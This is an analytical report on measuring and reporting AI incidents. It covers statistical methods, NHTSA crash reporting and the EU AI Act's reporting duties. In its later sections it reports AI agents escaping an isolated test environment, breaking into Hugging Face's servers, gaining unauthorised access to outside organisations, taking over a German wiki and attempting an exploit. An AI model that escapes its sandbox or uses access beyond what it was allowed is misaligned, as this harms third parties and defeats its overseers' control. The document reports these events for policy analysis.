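The number of records is also a poor measure of how many people were affected. One record covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, while others cover a single victim of fraud. An entry in the OECD monitor can cover a worldwide trend. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), for example, covers a year in which the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an article like this would normally count as an issue, not an incident.

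Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many events from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few that happen inside private organisations, affect marginalised groups or look like routine administration. One search supports the point about language. While researching manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the country's local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The election makes Kosovo unusual, so this result can't be scaled up to estimate a world total, but similar searches elsewhere would probably find more cases that the international press ignored.

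Press attention also changes over time. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose, according to TIME. The fall could mean that there was less discrimination, or that journalists had moved on to a newer subject. The OECD notes on the monitor's home page that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rise in reports may therefore partly reflect the growth of AI news.

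For the same reason, incident counts cannot show which company's product is safer. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the cases from 2025, while Claude, Gemini and Grok appeared in 11 each, but ChatGPT may have more cases because more people use it. A fair comparison would divide the number of incidents by some measure of use, such as the number of conversations. It would also have to account for the missing product names in most of the cases.

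### How much is missing?

In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, and half of those had three to five incidents each. At those rates, about 400 of 5,000 similar companies would have had an incident, and 200 of those would have had at least three, making at least 800 incidents in total. That is more than twice the 362 that the AI Incident Database had for the whole world.

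Far more than 5,000 companies use AI, so the database must miss most of what companies themselves call incidents. Many of those incidents may be too minor for the database to accept, and companies may interpret the word "incident" differently. The survey therefore shows a large gap, but not how many serious events are missing.

Monitoring software alone would not close the gap. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people had to report 38.3% of production incidents, which are faults in a running service, whether or not they harm anyone. The figure leaves out any fault that neither people nor software detected.

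Medicine has a longer record of measuring what reporting systems miss. Researchers can search patients' files for a drug's side effects and then check how many doctors reported to the authorities. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so doctors reported about one side effect in 17. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

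The medical studies show that a reporting system can miss most cases even when trained professionals run it. If AI incidents went unreported at the median rate in those studies, the 362 incidents for 2025 would represent about 6,000, but there is no strong reason to expect the same rate. Doctors know which drug a patient took and have an official place to report side effects, while a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system was involved. On the other hand, a single news article about a dramatic AI failure is enough to get it into a database.

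### Estimating the events on no list

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events do not appear on any list. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists use the same method with lists of patients.

If the first list has n₁ events, the second has n₂ and m events are on both, the estimated total is:

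N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 are in both. The first database includes 60 of the 200 incidents in the second, or 30%. If its 300 entries are also 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases together list 440 different incidents, so 560 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. This is clearly false for two databases built on the same news coverage, because both will include famous cases and miss those that no journalist heard about. If shared coverage of famous cases raises the overlap from 60 to 100, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 600.

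The problem would remain even if the databases picked independently from the news. Suppose the press covered 1,000 incidents and missed another 4,000. One database could find 30% of the covered incidents and the other 20%. Their lists would then have 300 and 200 incidents, with 60 in common. The estimate would be 1,000, the number of incidents in the news, when the true total was 5,000.

Mistakes in the records raise the estimate instead. If wrong dates keep an analyst from matching 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the overlap appears to be 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Anyone comparing the OECD monitor with the AI Incident Database would face this problem with DseWiki, because two of the monitor's entries for it have the wrong year. Careful matching by hand could fix this, but it would not reveal incidents that the press never covered.

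A better estimate needs at least one list that does not depend on the news, such as insurance claims, complaints to a consumer agency or reports that companies must file by law. The OECD has said it plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and decisions by regulators to its monitor. If it keeps these separate from the news reports, researchers could check how many incidents appear in both. Even then, the estimate would leave out harms that nobody notices, such as most of the €2 overcharges.

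## Can many reports together show a cause that no single report shows?

Drug regulators find side effects by comparing thousands of reports, each of which proves very little. If a doctor reports that a patient fainted after starting a new medicine, the cause may be the medicine, the illness, another medicine or a skipped meal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stores the report anyway. Researchers can search its public database, FAERS, for statistical links between drugs and side effects, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). If fainting makes up 8% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all the others, researchers need to explain the difference.

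### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, measures that difference:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

Suppose an agency has received 3,400 reports of problems with AI agents. Of these, 400 name Model M and 3,000 name other models.

| | Deleted data | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports naming Model M | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| Reports naming other models | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

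Here a is the number of reports that name Model M and describe deleted data, and b is the number that name Model M and describe anything else. The letters c and d are the same counts for all other models. Of the reports about Model M, 10% describe deleted data, compared with 2% of reports about other models, so the ratio is 5. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.4.

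Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and S. Davis tested the ratio on British drug reports in 2001. They counted a drug and reaction pair as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and a standard statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. They found 481 signals for 15 new drugs. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the illness being treated, and 17% needed further study.

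The ratio is popular because it can be calculated without knowing how many people took the drug. It also stays the same when all kinds of problem are under-reported equally. For example, if users of Model M report only one problem in ten, whatever its kind, a and b shrink by the same factor.

### Why a ratio of 5 is not a failure rate

Suppose Model M handled 10 million sessions and the other models handled 15 million, and users reported every deletion. Model M and the other models then deleted data at the same rate, 4 times per million sessions (40 in 10 million and 60 in 15 million). Deletions make up 10% of Model M's reports and 2% of the others', a ratio of 5, only because Model M has far fewer other problems, 36 per million sessions compared with 196. If its developer fixed half of those, the ratio would rise to about 9, even though Model M would delete data no more often than before.

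The ratio can also miss a real danger. If a model has every kind of failure twice as often as other models, its ratio is still 1 for each kind. A flaw that most models share also barely changes the ratio, because it raises c along with a, and many models do seem to make the same mistakes.

Publicity alone can produce a high ratio. Suppose Model M had 370 reports, of which 10 described deleted data, giving a ratio of about 1.4. A newspaper then covers one deletion, and 30 people report earlier losses that they had not reported at the time. Model M now has 40 reports of deleted data out of 400, and the ratio is 5. An investigator can check for this by comparing reports from before and after the story.

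A different mix of users has a similar effect. A chatbot with no access to files can't delete any, so a model popular with programmers, who often give it that access, will attract more reports of deletions. Suppose programmers wrote 320 of the 400 reports about Model M but only 480 of the 3,000 about other models, and that they reported all the deletions. Deletions would then make up 12.5% of programmers' reports both for Model M (40 of 320) and for other models (60 of 480), so the ratio among programmers would be 1.

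Companies may also collect reports differently. Suppose Model M's coding tool asks users whether the agent deleted anything each time they restore a backup, while users of other models have to find an email address to report a deletion. Model M will then have more reports for the same number of deletions.

The agency should therefore respond to a ratio of 5 by examining the 40 cases. A medical project called RADAR began investigating individual cases in this way in 1998. According to Gailmard and colleagues, its academic researchers found side effects of cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, which led to changes in the drugs' labels. For Model M, investigators would need the logs of the 40 sessions and, ideally, a chance to rerun some of them.

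### Who knows how much people use a model?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of use, such as sessions, tasks or miles. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage figures as the first unsolved problem with their proposal for AI. Regulators would need to know how widely companies have deployed a model and how often people make particular kinds of request.

The choice of measure can change which system looks safer. Suppose one agent deletes data in 4 of every 100,000 tasks and another in 2, but the first averages 20 commands per task and the second averages 5. The first agent then deletes data twice as often per task but half as often per command, with 2 deletions per million commands compared with 4. A customer choosing between them for a particular job would need each agent's deletion rate per task on that job, which neither average gives.

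For most AI products, the figures are probably as scattered as the logs. The developer can count requests that reach its servers, but one task may take a single request or several hundred. The application maker can count sessions and perhaps tasks, but the deployer may be the only one who knows how many of those sessions gave the agent access to data it could delete. If the model is open-weight and runs on customers' own computers, nobody has a complete count.

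### When the report names only the application

People usually know which application they were using, but often not which model it ran on. Suppose the 3,400 reports name only applications, and there are ten applications with 340 reports each. Each application sends some of its work to Model M and the rest to other models, and 40 of its reports concern sessions that ran on Model M.

| | Reports | Deleted data | Share |
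|---|---|---|---|
| Each application's sessions on Model M | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Each application's sessions on other models | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Each application in total | 340 | 10 | 2.9% |

Every application has the same share of deletions, so every application has a ratio of 1. The same reports gave Model M a ratio of 5, but that signal disappears when the reports leave out the model's name.

A model's name does not always identify the version, because a developer can release several versions under one name. If only the March version had the flaw, mixing its reports with five months of reports about sound versions would make the flaw harder to detect. The person reporting can usually give the date and the application, and the application's maker can look up which version handled the session if it kept the record. A reporting form could therefore collect a session number from the user and the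 version from the company.

### A working case: crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving AI driving systems. Its Standing General Order names 106 companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

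A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives these deadlines, which run from the day the company hears of the crash:

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
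| A vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

A company has to file even if it heard of the crash only from a news story or a lawsuit and has not confirmed it, so reports come in quickly but are often incomplete.

NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,425 of ADS crashes a year. The ADS estimate is surprisingly high, because Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found only 3,773 ADS filings from 2021 to August 2026. NHTSA must either expect rapid growth or have set its estimate too high.

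From those 3,773 filings, Jang removed 437 older versions of updated reports, 305 reports of crashes in parking lots or without confirmation that the system was on, and 363 additional reports of crashes already in the data, which left 2,668 distinct incidents. Another 218 were outside the study's scope, for example because the description showed that there had been no crash, which left 2,450. Counting every filing as a crash would have given a total 54% higher.

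### What the missing mileage prevents

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. This missing data was a problem for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, when it compared driverless cars with human drivers. Its researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of 736 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 to the police. Waymo vehicles were in 89 of these more serious crashes, Cruise vehicles in 50, and Zoox vehicles in 10.

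Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes happened without a human supervisor, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company could tell whether its cars, which had 50 crashes, were safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

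Without mileage data, a growing fleet can also appear to be getting less safe. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but its crash rate per mile fell.

Estimated mileage is a poor substitute for actual mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimated the miles driven in four cities from the company's announcements. Its figures imply about 10 crashes per million miles in Austin and 3 in Phoenix. But it divided the miles by each city's share of Waymo's total driving up to December 2025. Because Austin's service is newer, this method probably underestimates the city's recent miles and overestimates its crash rate.

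The same study merged different spellings of the software version names, then sorted the crashes by version. Reports that name only an AI application would lack this detail. Published crash reports may lack it too, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to publish one up-to-date record per crash. NHTSA declined to add mileage. It said the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. It also said that reporting mileage would add to companies' burden and that it can request mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between watching for incidents and comparing risks.

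### How recording habits distort the data

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing shares of crashes, much as the PRR does. The share of crashes that involved no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. This fits IIHS's finding that Waymo had 85% fewer such crashes per mile.

Comparing shares could also mislead, however. Reversing crashes at first seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang had counted a crash as severe if it caused a significant injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and every reversing crash had qualified only because someone towed the automated car. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

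Inconsistent labels caused another problem. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched for "None" in the data for 2021 to 2024 would find 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might mistake facts about one company for facts about driverless cars in general.

Companies differ in how much they know about crashes involving their Level 2 systems. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes. Even a company with good data collection may report late. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

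### What NHTSA changed, and what the reports led to

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because the agency often did not follow up for several days. Manufacturers no longer had to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that duplicates had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Because of these changes, a lower total after June 2025 would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

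In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue the order unchanged for three years. It rejected requests to include near misses and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

The reports have led to investigations, including one in October 2024 into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system copes with poor visibility, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. An investigation of Waymo shows more clearly how separate reports can reveal a common weakness. In May 2024, NHTSA had 22 reports of unexpected behaviour by Waymo's cars, including 17 collisions, some of them with gates, chains and parked vehicles. With only one report of a robotaxi hitting a chain across a driveway, the explanation may have been that the chain was hard to see. Waymo had filed crash reports under the order, though other incidents involved no collision.

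A year later, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles to improve how their software detected chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA cited this recall and an earlier one when it closed the case in July 2025, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

This partly supports NHTSA's position on mileage. The collisions were similar enough to justify an investigation, even without a crash rate. But to find out whether the new software had reduced such collisions, a regulator would need to know how far the cars had driven before and after the update.

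The order also misses dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that passes a stopped bus without causing one generates no report. NHTSA also uses complaints and news stories, and in July 2026 its head said the agency was planning tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road.

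### Could the same approach work for other AI?

Gailmard and colleagues propose a similar system for AI in general. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and other companies could report lesser ones voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would receive some protection from penalties, unless they had been wilfully negligent.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu and colleagues describe a method that checks, as each report arrives, whether a system is disproportionately harming some group of people. When they applied it to existing data on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. This shows that the calculation can work, but not that people would send in enough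 reports about AI systems.

People can report a failure only if they realise that an AI system was involved, and some who do have nowhere to report it. Wei and Heim found that not all developers had a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always record what had happened. Without a record of what happened, an agency could not sort the reports into the four groups that the PRR requires.

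Legal requirements don't necessarily produce the right data either. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to let users report problems, but companies only have to report illegal content to the government, not malfunctions.

Keeping the number of reports manageable can also leave too few to compare. Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a few severe kinds of event because too many trivial reports could bury the serious ones. NHTSA found that minor collisions rarely led to useful action, which supports their approach. But the PRR compares one kind of problem with all the others, so it depends on ordinary reports. A list restricted to disasters would also exclude the invoicing assistant's €2 overcharges, however many customers paid them. The proposed voluntary reports could help with both problems, though they would bring back the distortions from publicity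 and unequal reporting.

Gailmard and colleagues propose sending reports through existing agencies where possible, which avoids duplication but could scatter the evidence. If one model misreads numbers in a medical device, a car and a shopping assistant, the FDA, NHTSA and the consumer protection agency might each receive a few reports about a different product. Gailmard and colleagues suggest cross-referencing between agencies. To catch a flaw like this one, each agency would also have to record which model and version the product uses.

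## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report harm. One applies to AI systems for uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and controlling power networks. The other applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of a "serious incident", but the reports go to different authorities and the duties start on different dates. In December 2026, only the duty on model developers has any practical effect.

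### The four harms

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a listed kind of harm. The list is in Article 3(49) of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
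- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses fall outside the definition because one of these harms has to occur. The invoicing assistant's €2 overcharges probably fall outside it too, because no customer suffers a serious loss and the definition does not specify whether to add small losses together. The PocketOS deletion might have counted as serious harm to property, but general coding is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the coding agent's maker would not have had to report it under the high-risk rules.

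### Reporting a high-risk system

Article 73 of the AI Act (2024) places the first duty to report on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. If a product is built on another company's model, the provider is the application maker. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If that country is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

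A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs longer to investigate can file an incomplete report first.

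These deadlines are less strict than they look, because a company can know about a harm without knowing that AI was involved. For example, a software company may hear that a patient has died but have no reason to suspect its own product. The company is not yet aware of a serious incident, so its ten-day deadline has probably not started.

The deployer will often notice a problem before the provider does. Article 26(5) therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must follow the Article 73 procedure itself.

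After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects the evidence only briefly, because the provider can make changes once it has informed the authorities, without waiting for their permission. The rule also does not bind the model's developer, which could retire the version involved while the provider is still investigating. The Act's separate requirement to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months would probably help investigators more.

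The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it takes no action itself. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

### When a person makes the final decision

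The definition covers harm that a system causes indirectly, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples. In one, a system misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly rates someone as a bad risk, and the lender refuses them a loan. A person made the final decision in both cases, but the draft still treats the system as a cause. Mourad Seghir and Mario van den Broek of the consultancy RSM write that many companies had believed the reporting duty would not apply to them.

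Software that reads medical images is usually a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports about medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. A report of the patient's injury would normally go to the device regulator under older rules. A refused loan is not itself one of the four harms, so the scoring company would have to report it only if the refusal broke, for example, a ban on discrimination.

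A similar exception covers many companies that already report under EU laws on cybersecurity, financial firms' computer systems or critical services, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The exceptions save companies from reporting the same event twice, but they split the evidence of a shared fault among several regulators.

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and asked for comments, but it is unclear whether it has issued a final version. Changes to the Act in July 2026 set dates for several other guidelines but not for this one.

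### What the 2026 delay did

The July changes came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the regulation did not postpone it. But it covers only "high-risk AI systems", and the regulation did postpone Article 6, which sets the test for which systems are high-risk, along with the deployer's duty in Article 26 and the rules on keeping logs.

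The new version of Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that went on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026, so their providers owe no report under Article 73 for now. A regulator could respond that Article 6 already shows which systems the rules will cover, but the exemption makes it very hard to argue on that basis that providers must report now.

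Systems already on the market when the delayed rules take effect will remain exempt afterwards unless they are significantly redesigned. Suppose two companies sell hiring tools built on the same model, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. If both tools discriminate in the same way in 2029, only the second company has to report it, unless the first has significantly redesigned its tool. The regulation does not specify whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant redesign. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

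The regulation also changed who receives some reports. A provider will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the same company or group of companies developed both the model and the system. This rule has exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and regulated products. Providers of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines will also report to the AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's country.

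### Reporting by model developers

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

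The Act gives no number of days and says only "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice for developers is more precise:

| What happened | Limit under Article 73 | Limit in the code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other harm on the list | 15 days | 15 days |

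Companies that sign the code also agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They should include any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. The Commission published a template for developers' reports in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026).

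According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer must keep its records for at least five years and may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident. Grouping could be very useful for failures spread across many systems, because the AI Office would receive one report of a shared fault instead of dozens of reports of its effects.

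The duty is hard to reconcile with the definition of a serious incident, which describes harm from an AI system. A model causes no harm until someone builds it into a system or runs it as an agent. *AI Act incident notification* calls this mismatch a contradiction in the law. The code also sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although a breach is not one of the four harms in the definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission has said serious incidents include such breaches, but only in non-binding guidelines.

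Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures.

### One model, forty applications, eight countries

According to the draft guidance, one aim of Article 73 is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early. Even with every rule in force, that aim is hard to meet when a failure is spread across many deployed systems.

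Suppose that in 2029, forty companies sell hiring tools built on one model. Each tool went on sale after December 2027 and is used in two of eight EU countries. The model marks down applicants with career gaps, most of whom are women who took time off to raise children. This could be indirect sex discrimination, and therefore a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Recruiters make the final decisions, but under the draft guidance that does not break the causal link.

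| Party | Duty to report | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | None, though she may complain to an authority | One rejection |
| Employer | Tells the tool's maker, then the authority | Its own applicants |
| Each of the forty tool makers | Reports in both countries where its tool is in use | Its own customers' results, if they share them |
| Model developer | Reports to the AI Office if the model has systemic risk | CVs and scores on its servers, but probably not who got an interview |
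| Each national authority | Notifies the Commission | About ten reports on ten different products |
| Commission | None | All 80 reports, and any from the developer |

Only the Commission would receive all the reports. But Article 73 does not require a report to name the model behind a product, so the Commission would still have to find out that the forty tools shared a model.

The bigger danger is that nobody files a report. Suppose 30% of comparable applicants without a career gap get an interview. One tool maker checks 60 applicants with a gap and finds that 12 got an interview, rather than the expected 18. Chance alone would produce a result that low about 6% of the time, so the company may reasonably conclude that it has found no problem. Across all forty tools, 2,400 such applicants got 480 interviews instead of 720, which chance cannot explain. But no company has the combined figures,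 and authorities have received no reports from which to calculate them.

The Act has a category for harm that crosses borders, the "widespread infringement", which must be reported within two days. One version requires the same operator to commit the infringement in at least three member states. Each tool maker is a separate operator active in only two, so their combined eight countries do not count. The other version requires harm in at least two countries besides those where the infringement took place and the company is based. A tool sold in only two countries would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

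The model's developer is in the best position to find the fault. It could compare the scores for pairs of CVs that differ only by a career gap, but it would first need a reason to run that test, such as complaints from several tool makers. The code of practice commits developers to making it easier for application makers and users to report incidents to them, but Article 73 does not require a tool maker to contact the developer.

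If the same failure happened in December 2026, the employers and tool makers would not have to report it. The developer would be the only company in the chain with a reporting duty, and it would have no direct contact with the rejected applicants.

### OpenAI's reports to the Commission

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It had discovered its agents' role on 19 or 20 July, so under the code's five-day limit a first report was due by 24 or 25 July.

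Legal writers disagree about whether the Act required the attack to be reported. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, breached no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable. The answer depends largely on whether breaking into a company's servers counts as serious harm to property, or whether courts would accept the Commission's wider reading, which includes cybersecurity breaches.

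The report did not satisfy the AI Office. In October, the Commission disclosed that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

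It is less certain that OpenAI reported the DseWiki episode. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters asking about the wiki, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* (2026) took this to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier did not name the incident in his published remarks, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. Two news agencies thought he meant the wiki, which is the more natural reading, but it does not establish that OpenAI filed a second report.

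If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it may have done so voluntarily, because the mess the agents left for a volunteer to clean up is hard to classify as any of the four harms. If a duty did apply, the report could have been late. Visitors from OpenAI's network first viewed the wiki 78 days before Regnier spoke, and the filing date is not public.

A Commission spokesperson did confirm that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third episode. Independent researchers say that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The wording of Article 3(49) would make that interpretation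 easy to defend.

The Commission's options are limited even if it finds a breach. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, described these powers slightly too narrowly when he told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack before the fining power began on 2 August, so a fine for reporting it late would raise the question of whether that power covers earlier conduct.

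### Models that nobody has released

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The exemption lets companies experiment without first meeting rules written for products, but it does not clearly address an experiment that escapes and damages someone else's property.

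The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather reliable data. The agents' attack on outside servers does not fit that definition well, because OpenAI meant its test to stay in an isolated environment.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's wording makes that reading difficult to justify, since placing a model on the market means supplying it there for distribution or use. One of the Act's recitals gives the Commission some support. It exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties.

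Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging each case separately did not give companies legal certainty. He argued that the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, said that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's argument appeals to the purpose of the law, and a court might accept it, but Lagodinsky's is more useful to a company that has five days to decide whether to file. The July 2026 changes, which the EU adopted three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, left the exemption unchanged.

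Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, even though this one was. Only a small share of the agents in this attack ran on a model that was already public, which the research exemption could not cover. In a similar attack, every agent might run on an unreleased model and leave before doing serious damage. The developer could then argue that the Act did not apply to the model and that none of the four harms had occurred.

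GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends closing both gaps by requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A developer would then have to report such an attack even if the victim never noticed it.

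## What must be reported under California's SB 53 and other US rules?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain dangerous events to the state. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. But its threshold is so high that none of the year's escapes by AI agents has clearly met it, according to Fischer and Presta. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. No federal law requires developers to report such events, although the White House has told them to.

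### Who must report, and what

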